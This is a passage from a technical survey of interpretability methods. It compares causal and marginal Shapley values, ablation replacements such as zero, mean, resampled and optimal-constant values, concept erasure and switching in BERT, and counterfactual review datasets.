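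In the example with x1 and x2, the credit for x2 then depends on why the two are equal. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, and x2 gets 0.25. If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and x2 gets 0. For the bank's model, income would get credit because it affects savings.

Heskes and colleagues demonstrate their method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, because 13 °C is cool for early October but warm for December.

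People may well find the second explanation more natural, but the example has no correct answer to compare it with, and Heskes and colleagues say that user studies are still needed. The method also requires causal knowledge that a tester may not have. For the bike data, Heskes and colleagues had to specify that the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather. For features at the same level, they had to say whether a common cause or mutual influence explains the correlation. A tester who gets this wrong will get the wrong credits, even with full access to the model. *CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same sampling to measure how much a feature contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, and it requires the same causal knowledge.

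Another variant, asymmetric Shapley values, averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects, so the season gets all the credit for its effect through temperature. Heskes and colleagues show that these values can be unstable. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. When it returns 1, each input normally gets a credit of 1/4. Declaring that x1 comes before x2 changes the credits to 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, even if x1 has no influence on x2.

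### Effects on the outcome itself

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, leave the prediction out altogether. They define the importance of a feature by what intervening on it does to the real outcome Y:

Δᵢ = E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

The features are standardized, so the two values lie one standard deviation above and below the mean. Computing Δᵢ from an ordinary table of data requires causal assumptions. Flaxman and colleagues built these assumptions into the training data. They generated synthetic tables from random causal models, computed the true effects, and trained a network to predict those effects from a table alone.

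On new synthetic tables with five features and linear, non-Gaussian relationships, the network's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. When the causal models included a hidden common cause, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.48. SHAP was not designed to estimate these effects, so the comparison mainly measures how wrong a user would be to treat SHAP values as estimates of them. The test tables came from the same families of causal models as the training tables, which favours the network.

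Results on real data were more mixed. In a marketing experiment, a company had randomly chosen which customers received an e-mail and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a column containing a noisy copy of the outcome, which cannot affect the outcome. FADO estimated an effect of +1.03 for this column and −0.01 for the e-mail, whose effect in the experiment was +0.22. Across 124 other randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trial results. That is encouraging, but random assignment removes the confounding that makes causal effects hard to estimate.

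Flaxman and colleagues also point out that Janzing and colleagues' result holds only for a "flat" causal graph, in which no feature causes another. This is a good reason not to read marginal Shapley values as effects in the world, but not an objection to using them to describe a model, because a program's input fields do form a flat graph.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, approach the problem from the other end and ask what it means for a feature to have no importance. Their definitions include these four:

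- Functional: changing the feature never changes the prediction if the other features stay fixed.
- Statistical: the feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known.
- Risk-based: the best predictor without the feature is as accurate as the best predictor with it.
- Causal: intervening on the feature doesn't change the distribution of the outcome.

A feature can be statistically unimportant even though changing it would change the model's prediction or the real outcome. If a model averages two identical columns, each column is statistically unimportant given the other, but editing either one changes the prediction. If income affects repayment only through savings, income is statistically unimportant once savings are known, but raising it would change repayment. Raskutti and colleagues also warn that, while a feature with no effect always gets a causal Shapley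 value of zero, a feature whose positive and negative contributions cancel can get zero too.

### Choosing the effect for the question

To audit a model, the tester should edit the input and measure how the prediction changes. For Shapley values, this means marginal sampling. This can show, for example, whether a lender's model uses the postcode field. It can't rule out that the model treats residents of some postcodes worse through other fields, so an auditor who cares about that also has to examine how those fields correlate with postcode.

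Advice to a person should rest on the effect of an action, including its effects on other features. The loan applicant needs to know that a raise would probably take her from 0.6 to 0.65, and neither marginal nor conditional sampling is designed to estimate this. To estimate it, the adviser needs at least a rough causal order of the features. If the person cares about the outcome rather than the prediction, as a patient cares about her actual risk of heart disease rather than the risk a model predicts, the adviser also needs evidence that the action changes the outcome.

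Scientific inference is about the outcome, and it requires an experiment or explicit causal assumptions. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under demanding conditions, editing a model's input can reveal the direct causes of an outcome. The model must reproduce the true probabilities exactly, the data must reflect every dependence in the causal graph, no relevant variable may be missing, and no feature may be a consequence of the outcome. The drowning model fails these conditions because it omits temperature. If it included temperature and met the other conditions, editing the ice-cream figure would have no effect on its prediction. Even then, the test would miss causes that act only through other features, as income does in the bank's model.

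## Choosing what replaces a removed feature

Marginal and conditional sampling are two ways to fill an input field whose value the tester wants to hide. Researchers also have to choose replacement values inside a network, where they have more options. In the table, A(x) is the value a component normally takes on input x, and X′ is a random input from the same dataset.

| Replacement | What the tester writes in place of A(x) |
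|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | E[A(X′)], the average over the dataset |
| Resampled value | A(X′), the value from a random input |
| Paired counterfactual | A(x′), where x′ is an edited version of x |
| Noise | A(x) + Z, where Z is a random number |
| Conditional sample | A(X′) for an X′ with B(X′) = B(x), where B stands for the other features |
| Optimal constant | a*, the constant that changes the output least on average |

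Removed words and pixels can be replaced in similar ways, for example with a mask token or a grey patch, but in these cases the test result depends heavily on how well the model handles the replacement.

### A component with two values

Suppose a component takes the value 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half, and the model's output is the distance of that value from 5. The output is 1 whichever value the component takes. In a second model, the output is the component's value, so it depends entirely on which value the component takes. The table gives the average squared change in the output under each replacement.

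| Replacement | Output is the distance from 5 | Output is the value itself |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 16 | 26 |
| Mean (5) | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 0 | 2 |
| Value from a paired input that has the other value | 0 | 4 |
| Noise of +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional sample, if the other features reveal the value | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |

In the first model, replacing the feature with zero gives a squared error of 16, because the output jumps from 1 to 5. The mean of 4 and 6 is 5, a value that never occurs, and using it gives an error of 1 because the output drops from 1 to 0. Resampling gives an error of 0, and so does the optimal constant, which can be either 4 or 6. In the second model, the best constant is 5, which is always wrong by 1, so its squared error is 1. Resampling is right half the time and wrong by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of 2.

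### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain such differences by separating two effects of replacing a component: deletion, which removes the information the component carried about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information.

They illustrate this with a classifier that tells two inputs apart through a single component. If the classifier only lost that component's information, it should give each label a probability of 0.5. If the tester instead spoofs the component by writing in its value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The measured effect is much larger with spoofing, although the component originally carried the same information in both cases. Spoofing can also produce a combination of contradictory values that never occurred in training.

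When the output is the distance from 5, there is nothing to delete, so every non-zero error in that column comes from spoofing. When the output is the value itself, deletion accounts for an error of 1, and spoofing accounts for the rest, which is 25 when the replacement is zero and 1 when it is resampled.

### Zero, mean and resampled values

Zero is the easiest replacement to use, since it requires no data. It works best in a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, because such a model has learned to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson point out that retraining an existing model with dropout doesn't solve the problem, because it changes the model being tested and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components. Zero is also a natural choice for testing whether a component can be permanently removed from the model.

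The mean is a reasonable guess at a component's value, and it is the best constant replacement if the rest of the computation is linear and the tester measures squared error. Most networks are far from linear, so the mean can be an arbitrarily bad replacement, as it is for the model that computes the distance from 5.

Replacing a component with its mean can fail at the last position in the text. Researchers usually compute a separate mean for each position, but only the longest prompt in a dataset reaches the last one. The mean there is that prompt's own value, so replacing the component with it removes nothing. Li and Janson avoided this by pooling the later positions.

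Resampling applies marginal sampling to a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled choice, because each replacement is a value that the network produced. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once on the result, while resampling runs the model on each replacement and averages the effects. However, a resampled value often carries specific false information, and the tester needs enough draws for a stable average.

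Both methods delete only information that varies across the chosen dataset, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If a component always has the value 5 and the output is that value, replacing it with zero changes the output by 5, while replacing it with the mean, a resampled value or the optimal constant changes nothing. This can help a tester who is studying how a model picks a name and doesn't want to count grammar processing that is the same in every prompt. But the effect is then defined relative to the dataset, so a report that a component "doesn't matter" may only mean that it does the same thing throughout the dataset.

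### Paired inputs, noise and conditional samples

A paired input lets the tester choose which information to remove. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 correctly completes the sentence "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to" with "John". The paired prompt has the same wording but different names. Copying a component's value from the run on the paired prompt into the original run removes the component's information about the original names but keeps its information about the rest of the sentence, so the new value rarely conflicts with the rest of the network.

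The choice of pair also determines what the test measures. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, notes that if the paired prompt contains a random name, the test measures how the model chooses the right name over a random one, not how it produces the right name at all. Good pairs are easy to write for fixed templates but may not exist for general behaviour. When several kinds of pair are possible, the choice may affect details more than the main finding. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) altered protein sequences in four ways to find the circuit that detects repeated segments, and concluded that the choice affected the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

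Adding noise to a feature is hard to justify as a way of removing it, because some of the original information remains and the measured effect depends on how much noise the tester adds. For example, if a model's output is simply the feature's value, doubling the noise from ±1 to ±2 raises the squared error from 1 to 4.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They added noise to the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored the original value of one part of the network at a time to see which parts brought the right answer back. Li and Janson repeated this with fitted constants in place of noise. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constants. The constants also showed larger differences between groups of layers. With constants, restoring the most important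 group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no such group recovered more than 20.2%. For groups in the middle of the network, which probably matter little, the average was 1.7% with constants and 7.0% with noise.

Conditional sampling avoids contradictions between the replacement and the other features. For images, researchers have approximated it by sampling a pixel to fit the patch around it, or by having a generative model fill the gap. Conditional sampling works badly for components, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. The sample would nearly restore the original value, so the test would show no effect even if the output depends on the component.

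### The optimal constant

Li and Janson propose choosing the constant that does the least damage. Let f(x) be the model's normal output, f(x, a) its output when the tester sets the component to a, and L a measure of the difference between two outputs. The optimal constant is

a* = argminₐ E[L(f(X, a), f(X))]

In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks.

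No other replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller average loss, and the proof is short. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component has the value a. Zero ablation has the loss g(0), and mean ablation has the loss g(mean). Resampling draws a at random, independently of the input, so its loss is the average of g(a) over the draws. An average can't be smaller than the smallest value it includes, and g(a*) is the smallest value of g. Therefore

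E[g(A)] ≥ g(a*)

for any random replacement A that doesn't depend on the input. Since the constant tells the model nothing about the input either, Li and Janson attribute the whole of any excess over g(a*) to spoofing.

The proof doesn't cover paired inputs, noise or conditional samples, because those replacements depend on the input. They can have a smaller loss than the optimal constant just by leaving information in place. For example, noise of ±0.1 in the second model gives an error of only 0.01.

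In 2024, Li and Janson compared the replacements on the name task in GPT-2 small. They removed each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one text position at a time) and measured the gap between the altered and original predictions. The percentages are medians across these heads and blocks.

| Replacement | Optimal gap as a share of this gap | Rank correlation with paired replacement | Mean gap |
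|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |
| Paired counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |

The paper interprets almost nine-tenths of the effect that zero ablation found for a typical component as spoofing. The optimal constant is proven to have the smallest gap among replacements that ignore the input, so the rank correlations are more informative than the gap sizes. They show that the optimal constant orders components much as paired replacement does, and that zero ablation agrees with paired replacement least. This is agreement between two methods, not a comparison with a known answer. The effect sizes also agree less well than the median suggests, since the mean gap is about eight times larger under paired replacement than under the optimal constant.

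Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant may not remove all spoofing. If a component always sends strong, exact information, there may be no neutral value to replace it with. The constant may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use for the task. They consider this second problem unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping spare mechanisms.

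That second possibility is a bigger concern when a tester keeps a small circuit and fits constants for everything outside it. Researchers had already worked out a circuit for the name task by hand. With mean, resampled or paired replacements, an automatic search found circuits with fewer connections and a gap 84–85% smaller than the manual circuit's. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% smaller. Li and Janson conclude that the other replacements had unfairly penalised a good circuit. But the fitted constants may also have supplied part of what the circuit lacked, which would make any reasonable circuit look better.

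*MIB* used the same search method with three kinds of replacement and scored the resulting circuits by how far their behaviour departed from the full model's, so lower is better. For the name task in GPT-2, the scores were 0.03 for paired inputs, 0.29 for the mean and 0.30 for the optimal constant. However, *MIB* evaluated all the circuits with paired inputs, which favours circuits found that way. On a model that researchers had trained to contain a known circuit, where higher is better, paired inputs scored 0.73, the optimal constant 0.77 and the mean 0.78. So the large advantage of paired inputs in the first test seems to come mostly from the evaluation. The optimal constant did not clearly improve on the mean in either test, and *MIB* also reports that fitting optimal constants in full becomes impractical as models grow.

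### When the choice matters

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) shows that the choice of replacement can barely affect the result of a necessity test but determine the result of a sufficiency test. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and identified the components that contributed most to each prediction. The necessity test replaced these components, and the sufficiency test replaced everything else.

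| Replacement | Necessity test: prediction changes | Sufficiency test: prediction survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled value | 75% | 3% |

In the necessity test, a large contribution disappears whatever value replaces it. The sufficiency test replaces values across almost the whole network, so the side effects accumulate. Zero also has an advantage there, because zeroing everything outside the circuit removes contributions that push against the predicted word. In this model, those contributions are typically twenty times as large as the net push towards the word, so removing them can give it a higher score than in the intact model.

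Oskin then searched for smaller sets of components that preserve the prediction when everything else at that position is zero, and found a median size of eight out of 46,080. To check that this result didn't depend on using zeros, Oskin replaced the other components with a linear approximation of what they normally add. A simpler search needed a median of 18 components with the approximation and 16 with zeros. This is good evidence that small sufficient sets exist, but not that they produce the prediction on their own, because the approximation depends on the input. The approximation alone produced the right word for a quarter of the predictions, and Oskin excluded those predictions.

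Other sufficiency tests are similarly fragile. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested circuits for a task called docstring, using values from paired prompts as replacements. When it used mean values instead, accuracy fell to zero for circuits in two models but stayed at 92% in another. The paper suggests that results become more sensitive to the replacement as the tester removes more of the network's connections. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of attention heads retained 69.9% of a Llama model's accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, although zeroing the set itself lowered accuracy by only 5.6%. One explanation the paper offers is that zeroing the other heads removed some that were interfering.

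The results of necessity tests on components with large effects have depended much less on the choice of replacement. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) identified five of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads as important for mathematics and removed them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 40.6 percentage points when the heads were replaced with zeros and 36.3 when they were replaced with means. Accuracy fell by 60.2 and 55.4 points on an arithmetic test, and by 1.0 point on general tests with either replacement. The differences between zeros and means are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

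*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples to give sums that were too high by one. Removing a group of attention heads made the model return to ordinary addition in every case, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from a paired prompt. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found that removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks hurt performance about as much as removing another task's circuit, and they reached the same conclusions with zeros and means.

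These results are consistent with the large gaps Li and Janson measured. Their percentages describe the median component, which probably has little effect on the name task, so even a small disturbance from the replacement can make up most of what the test measures. Bair and colleagues, by contrast, removed heads they had chosen for their large effects.

Replacing a component's value with zero is also nearly the same as replacing it with the component's mean if that mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed the 1% of units most closely tied to various grammatical patterns and compared the drops in accuracy under the two replacements. The correlation between the drops was at least 0.988 in five model families with mean activations close to zero, but 0.541 in GPT-2, whose means often differ clearly from zero. Some of the evidence against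 using zero comes from experiments on GPT-2 and may be weaker for newer models. A tester can quickly check whether the means are close enough to zero by comparing each component's mean with how much its values vary.

### Comparing a swap with a deletion

Spoofing can itself be informative, because false information can only mislead a model that uses it. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, therefore compare two interventions on the same component. One swaps in the component's value from a similar prompt, and the other sets it to zero. If Y is the score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one, their measures are

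S_swap = E[(Y − Y_swap)²] / (2 Var(Y))

S_zero = E[(Y − Y_zero)²] / (2 Var(Y))

A positive difference S_swap − S_zero means that wrong content does more damage than a zero.

When GPT-2 small answered factual questions, swapping in the first MLP block's value from another prompt did more damage than doing the same to any of the other 23 parts of the network tested. Zeroing the block did less than half as much damage (swapping did 2.31 times as much), and by that measure it ranked only ninth. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in the block's value from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th in the model's ranking of next words. On the name task, zeroing the same block did more damage than swapping, so which method does more damage depends on the component's role in the task.

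Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with the mean in place of zero and again found a positive difference, of 0.067. This adds less support than it seems to, because in a roughly linear model almost any component that carries useful information would give a positive difference. In such a model, a random swap produces about twice the squared error that the mean does, as in the example where the output is the component's value.

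A more convincing check was to keep only the two highest-ranked parts and set the other 22 to zero. Even though this test used zeros, the model retained 70.0% accuracy with the top two parts from the swap ranking, compared with 57.4% with the top two from the zeroing ranking.

### Which replacement to use

For most tests of internal components, a sensible order of preference is:

1. A value from a paired input, if the tester can write pairs that differ only in the information under study.
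2. Resampled values from a relevant dataset, averaged over many draws, if there are no good pairs.
3. The mean, if resampling needs too many runs, or an optimal constant if the tester suspects that spoofing explains the result and can afford to fit one.
4. Zero, mainly to study permanent removal or a contribution that is the same for every input.

Noise is useful mostly for repeating earlier work, and conditional sampling is better suited to inputs than to components.

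Testers should report results for at least two replacements, preferably ones that fail in different ways. Resampling and the mean make a good pair, because resampling can insert specific false information, while the mean may be a value that never occurs. Zero and the mean make a poor pair if the mean is close to zero. A sufficiency test also needs a run that keeps nothing and a run that keeps a random set of the same size as the one being tested. Oskin found that 12% of predictions survived with every component at one position set to zero, so those predictions can't be credited to any circuit.

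If the replacements give different results, the pattern can help explain why. An effect that appears only when the component is set to zero may occur because zeroing removes a constant contribution, or because zero is a value the component never takes. If resampling has a large effect and the optimal constant has almost none, a wrong value from the component can change the model's output, but the model hardly needs the information the component carries about the input. The tester should then report both numbers, not only the one that supports the explanation.

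## Erasing a concept or changing its value

A tester can overwrite a neuron's value directly, but a concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, isn't stored in a single place. The tester has to either rewrite the text so that it expresses a different value of the concept, or find and edit the numbers inside the network that encode it. Both kinds of edit can leave part of the concept in place, and both can change other things as well.

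### Erasing a property from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs using BERT's activations, the activations contain information about parts of speech, but BERT may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed erasing the information and checking whether BERT gets worse at its task. The method has four steps:

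1. Train a linear probe for the property. It computes weighted sums of the activations, and each set of weights defines a direction.
2. Subtract from every activation vector the part that lies along those directions. For a single direction w of length 1, the vector h becomes h − (w·h)w, and the probe now computes the same sum for every input.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until a probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common answer.
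4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the network and measure the change in its output.

The first three steps are an existing algorithm, iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from its last layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions, since any loss of information might lower BERT's accuracy. Before either change, BERT got about 57% of the hidden words right.

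| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy, random directions removed | BERT's accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
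| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The two rows on phrases show why a probe's accuracy is poor evidence that a model uses the information. The probe found the start of a phrase 85.5% of the time, against 59.3% for guessing the most common answer, yet erasing that information lowered BERT's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Erasing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the", but only from 42.9% to 34.3% on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

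The row on grammatical role is inconclusive because the procedure erased almost everything. Elazar and colleagues count grammatical role among the properties that matter for word prediction, based on a second experiment in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Erasing grammatical role in that experiment lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. But removing 738 random directions out of BERT's 768 lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop comes from having almost no activations left.

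Elazar and colleagues added another control for damage to other properties. They gave the network the correct value of the erased property, retrained its output layer and checked whether accuracy recovered. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57%. However, the retrained layer had the correct part of speech of the hidden word, which BERT originally had to guess, and such a large hint could make up for a lot of unrelated damage. They accept that the erasure may remove unrelated properties even when this control succeeds.

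### What erasing leaves behind and what it damages

INLP removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers can rebuild the erased property from what remains. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The model may therefore still be using a property even if erasing it from an early layer leaves the output unchanged.

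Damage to correlated properties causes the opposite mistake. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe may rely on other features even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes trained to maximize the distance between the class boundary and the nearest examples. If another feature separates those examples, giving it a little weight increases that distance, so the trained probe uses it. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes part of that other feature too.

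For example, suppose the review classifier that depends only on "superb" has two activations, one for "superb" and one for exclamation marks. Each is 1 if the feature is present and −1 if it is absent. A tester wants to erase the exclamation marks, but because the two features are correlated, the probe gives "superb" a weight of 0.6 and the marks a weight of 0.8.

| The review contains | Share of reviews | Activations before | Activations after one projection |
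|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" and exclamation marks | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| "superb" only | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| exclamation marks only | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| neither | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.16, 0.12) |

The classifier uses only the first number. That number used to be the same with or without exclamation marks, but now a review with "superb" has 0.16 if it contains them and 1.12 if it doesn't. One projection has made the classifier sensitive to a feature it ignored. Exclamation marks can also still be predicted, because guessing that they are present whenever the first number is positive is right for 90% of reviews, so the procedure runs again. All four points now lie on one line, and projecting out that line sets everything to zero. The classifier can no longer tell any reviews apart, and the tester wrongly concludes that it relied on exclamation marks.

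Kumar and colleagues found the same thing in trained networks. They trained "clean" classifiers only on examples with one value of a concept, so the classifiers had no opportunity to learn to use it and erasing it should have no effect. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the concept was negation, the presence of words like "no" and "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing whenever negation and contradiction were at all correlated in the data used for erasing, but not when they were uncorrelated.

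Stopping the erasure early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to erase was sentence length. When the two labels agreed in 80% of cases, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure began.

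Removing random directions can't detect this kind of damage, because random directions don't line up with the correlated feature. A better control is to run the same erasure on a classifier known to ignore the concept. If that classifier's behavior changes, the method is suspect.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) noted in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that earlier criticism had covered only linear methods of erasing a concept. Other methods switch a concept to a different value, for instance from singular to plural. To compare erasing with switching, they trained separate validation probes that play no part in making the edit. One probe estimates the target property from the edited activations, and another estimates a property that the edit should leave unchanged.

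Their scores use the total variation distance d between two sets of probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities for the target property after the edit, and let Q be its probabilities for the other property. For a property with k possible values:

- completeness of a switch: C = 1 − d(P, goal), where the goal gives the new value a probability of 1;
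- completeness of an erasure: C = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × d(P, uniform), where "uniform" gives every value the same probability;
- selectivity: S = 1 − d(Q after, Q before)/m, where m is the largest distance that Q could have moved;
- reliability: R = 2CS/(C + S), the harmonic mean of the two.

Suppose a tester switches a subject from singular to plural, and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, so completeness is 0.9. The edit also lowers the other probe's probability that a nearby noun is plural from 0.8 to 0.48. This is a change of 0.32 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Reliability, the harmonic mean of the two scores, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.75. The two kinds of average differ more in extreme cases. An edit that does nothing has a selectivity of 1 and a completeness near 0, so its ordinary average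 would be about 0.5, but its harmonic mean would be near 0.

Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT with sentences like "the boy with the keys [verb] the door". The target property is the grammatical number of "boy", which the verb should agree with, and the property to leave unchanged is the number of "keys". They used 40% of a large set of Wikipedia sentences to train the probes needed for the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes and the rest for testing. They made the two properties independent in the validation probes' training data, so that a probe couldn't predict one property from the other. They left the natural correlation in the training data for the editing probes, as most testers would have to.

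The table gives each method's results in BERT's last layer, at the setting that made it most reliable.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | switches, nonlinear | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | switches, nonlinear | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
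| INLP | erases, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

No method was reliable at every layer. The nonlinear methods, which adjust the activations until a nonlinear probe predicts the new value, did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best in layers 10 to 12. Throughout, switching a concept's value was more reliable than erasing the concept.

The comparison between AlterRep and INLP is the most informative because both used the same trained probes. INLP removes the part of the activations along the probes' directions, while AlterRep moves that part to the other side of each probe's boundary. Some of the difference in their results probably comes from how the score works. A switch counts as complete if the activations land anywhere well beyond the validation probe's boundary, but an erasure counts as complete only if they land where that probe gives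 singular and plural equal probability. The validation probe was also never trained on such a case, since an English subject is always singular or plural. Canby and colleagues consider this explanation and see it as a problem with erasure itself, not with INLP or RLACE in particular. In either case, it is hard for a tester to show that an erasure worked, and the activations it produces may not match any possible sentence.

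Even AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 covers only one other property. The edit could also have changed the verb's tense or the sentence's topic, and no probe tested for either. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but after AlterRep, at most settings, it almost always chose the wrong one, as one would expect if the information about grammatical number in the last layer determines the verb form.

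*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scores to two newer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M, and proposed HDMI, a method that edits activations without a probe. HDMI subtracts the model's score for the original verb form, such as "is", from its score for the form the model should switch to, such as "are", and repeatedly changes the activations in the direction that increases the difference. On the Wikipedia sentences with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HDMI had a completeness of 0.94, a selectivity of 0.81 and a reliability of 0.87. Reliability was 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. On one task from another grammar benchmark, CausalGym, HDMI scored lower than FGSM, 0.63 to 0.96. Khorasani and colleagues didn't include any erasure methods.

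HDMI's high score doesn't make it a good test of an explanation. By default it edits the last layer, and it pushes the output directly towards one word and away from another. That would change the verb in any model, even one whose choice of verb doesn't depend on the subject's number. The validation probes show that the edited activations look plural, but not that this caused the verb to change. To test whether the output depends on a concept, the tester has to edit the concept without directly pushing the output towards a particular word.

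### People rewriting reviews

Rewriting the text avoids impossible activations, because the network computes its activations from a real sentence. Abraham and colleagues built the CEBaB dataset this way in 2022. They paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews, changing one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping the rest the same. The new version had to be positive or negative about the chosen aspect, or leave it out. In a simplified example, a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter gets four stars, and the same review rewritten to call the lobster terrible gets two.

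Five people labelled each of the resulting 15,089 texts for all four aspects and gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the chosen aspect had the intended value. Labelling every aspect also shows whether an edit accidentally changed one of the other three, but not whether it changed the tone or length. Some edits were extensive, and in many of them the writers replaced most of the original text.

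Running a model on both versions of a review measures the individual effect, which is the causal concept effect for a single case. Changing the food from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's predicted ratings by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the classifier's ratings more than people's. An explanation of this classifier should report 1.42, even though 0.98 is closer to what a reader would expect.

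To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues compare its estimate with the measured effect for each pair of texts, x and x′:

error = average of Dist(f(x′) − f(x), estimate)

Here f gives the model's scores for the five possible star ratings, so each effect is a list of five changes. They compared the two lists using three distances. The first measures only the difference in direction, the second only the difference in size, and the third, Euclidean distance, reflects both.

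Most methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another original review whose aspects match those of the rewritten one and uses the model's output on that review as a stand-in. For the BERT classifier, this baseline was the best method overall. INLP tied with it on direction, and a regression that predicts the model's output from the aspect labels matched the best score on one of the distances. The concept methods TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not match it. The comparison somewhat favoured the baseline, because it used predicted aspect labels and was given the aspect's new value, information that TCAV and ConceptSHAP lacked. Still, the result showed that the concept methods of 2022 added little to a simple search for similar reviews.

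### Texts written by language models

Having people edit texts is slow and expensive. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) instead prompted a language model to change one concept and leave confounding concepts unchanged. Explanations based on these rewrites did very well on CEBaB, better than those based on matching similar texts.

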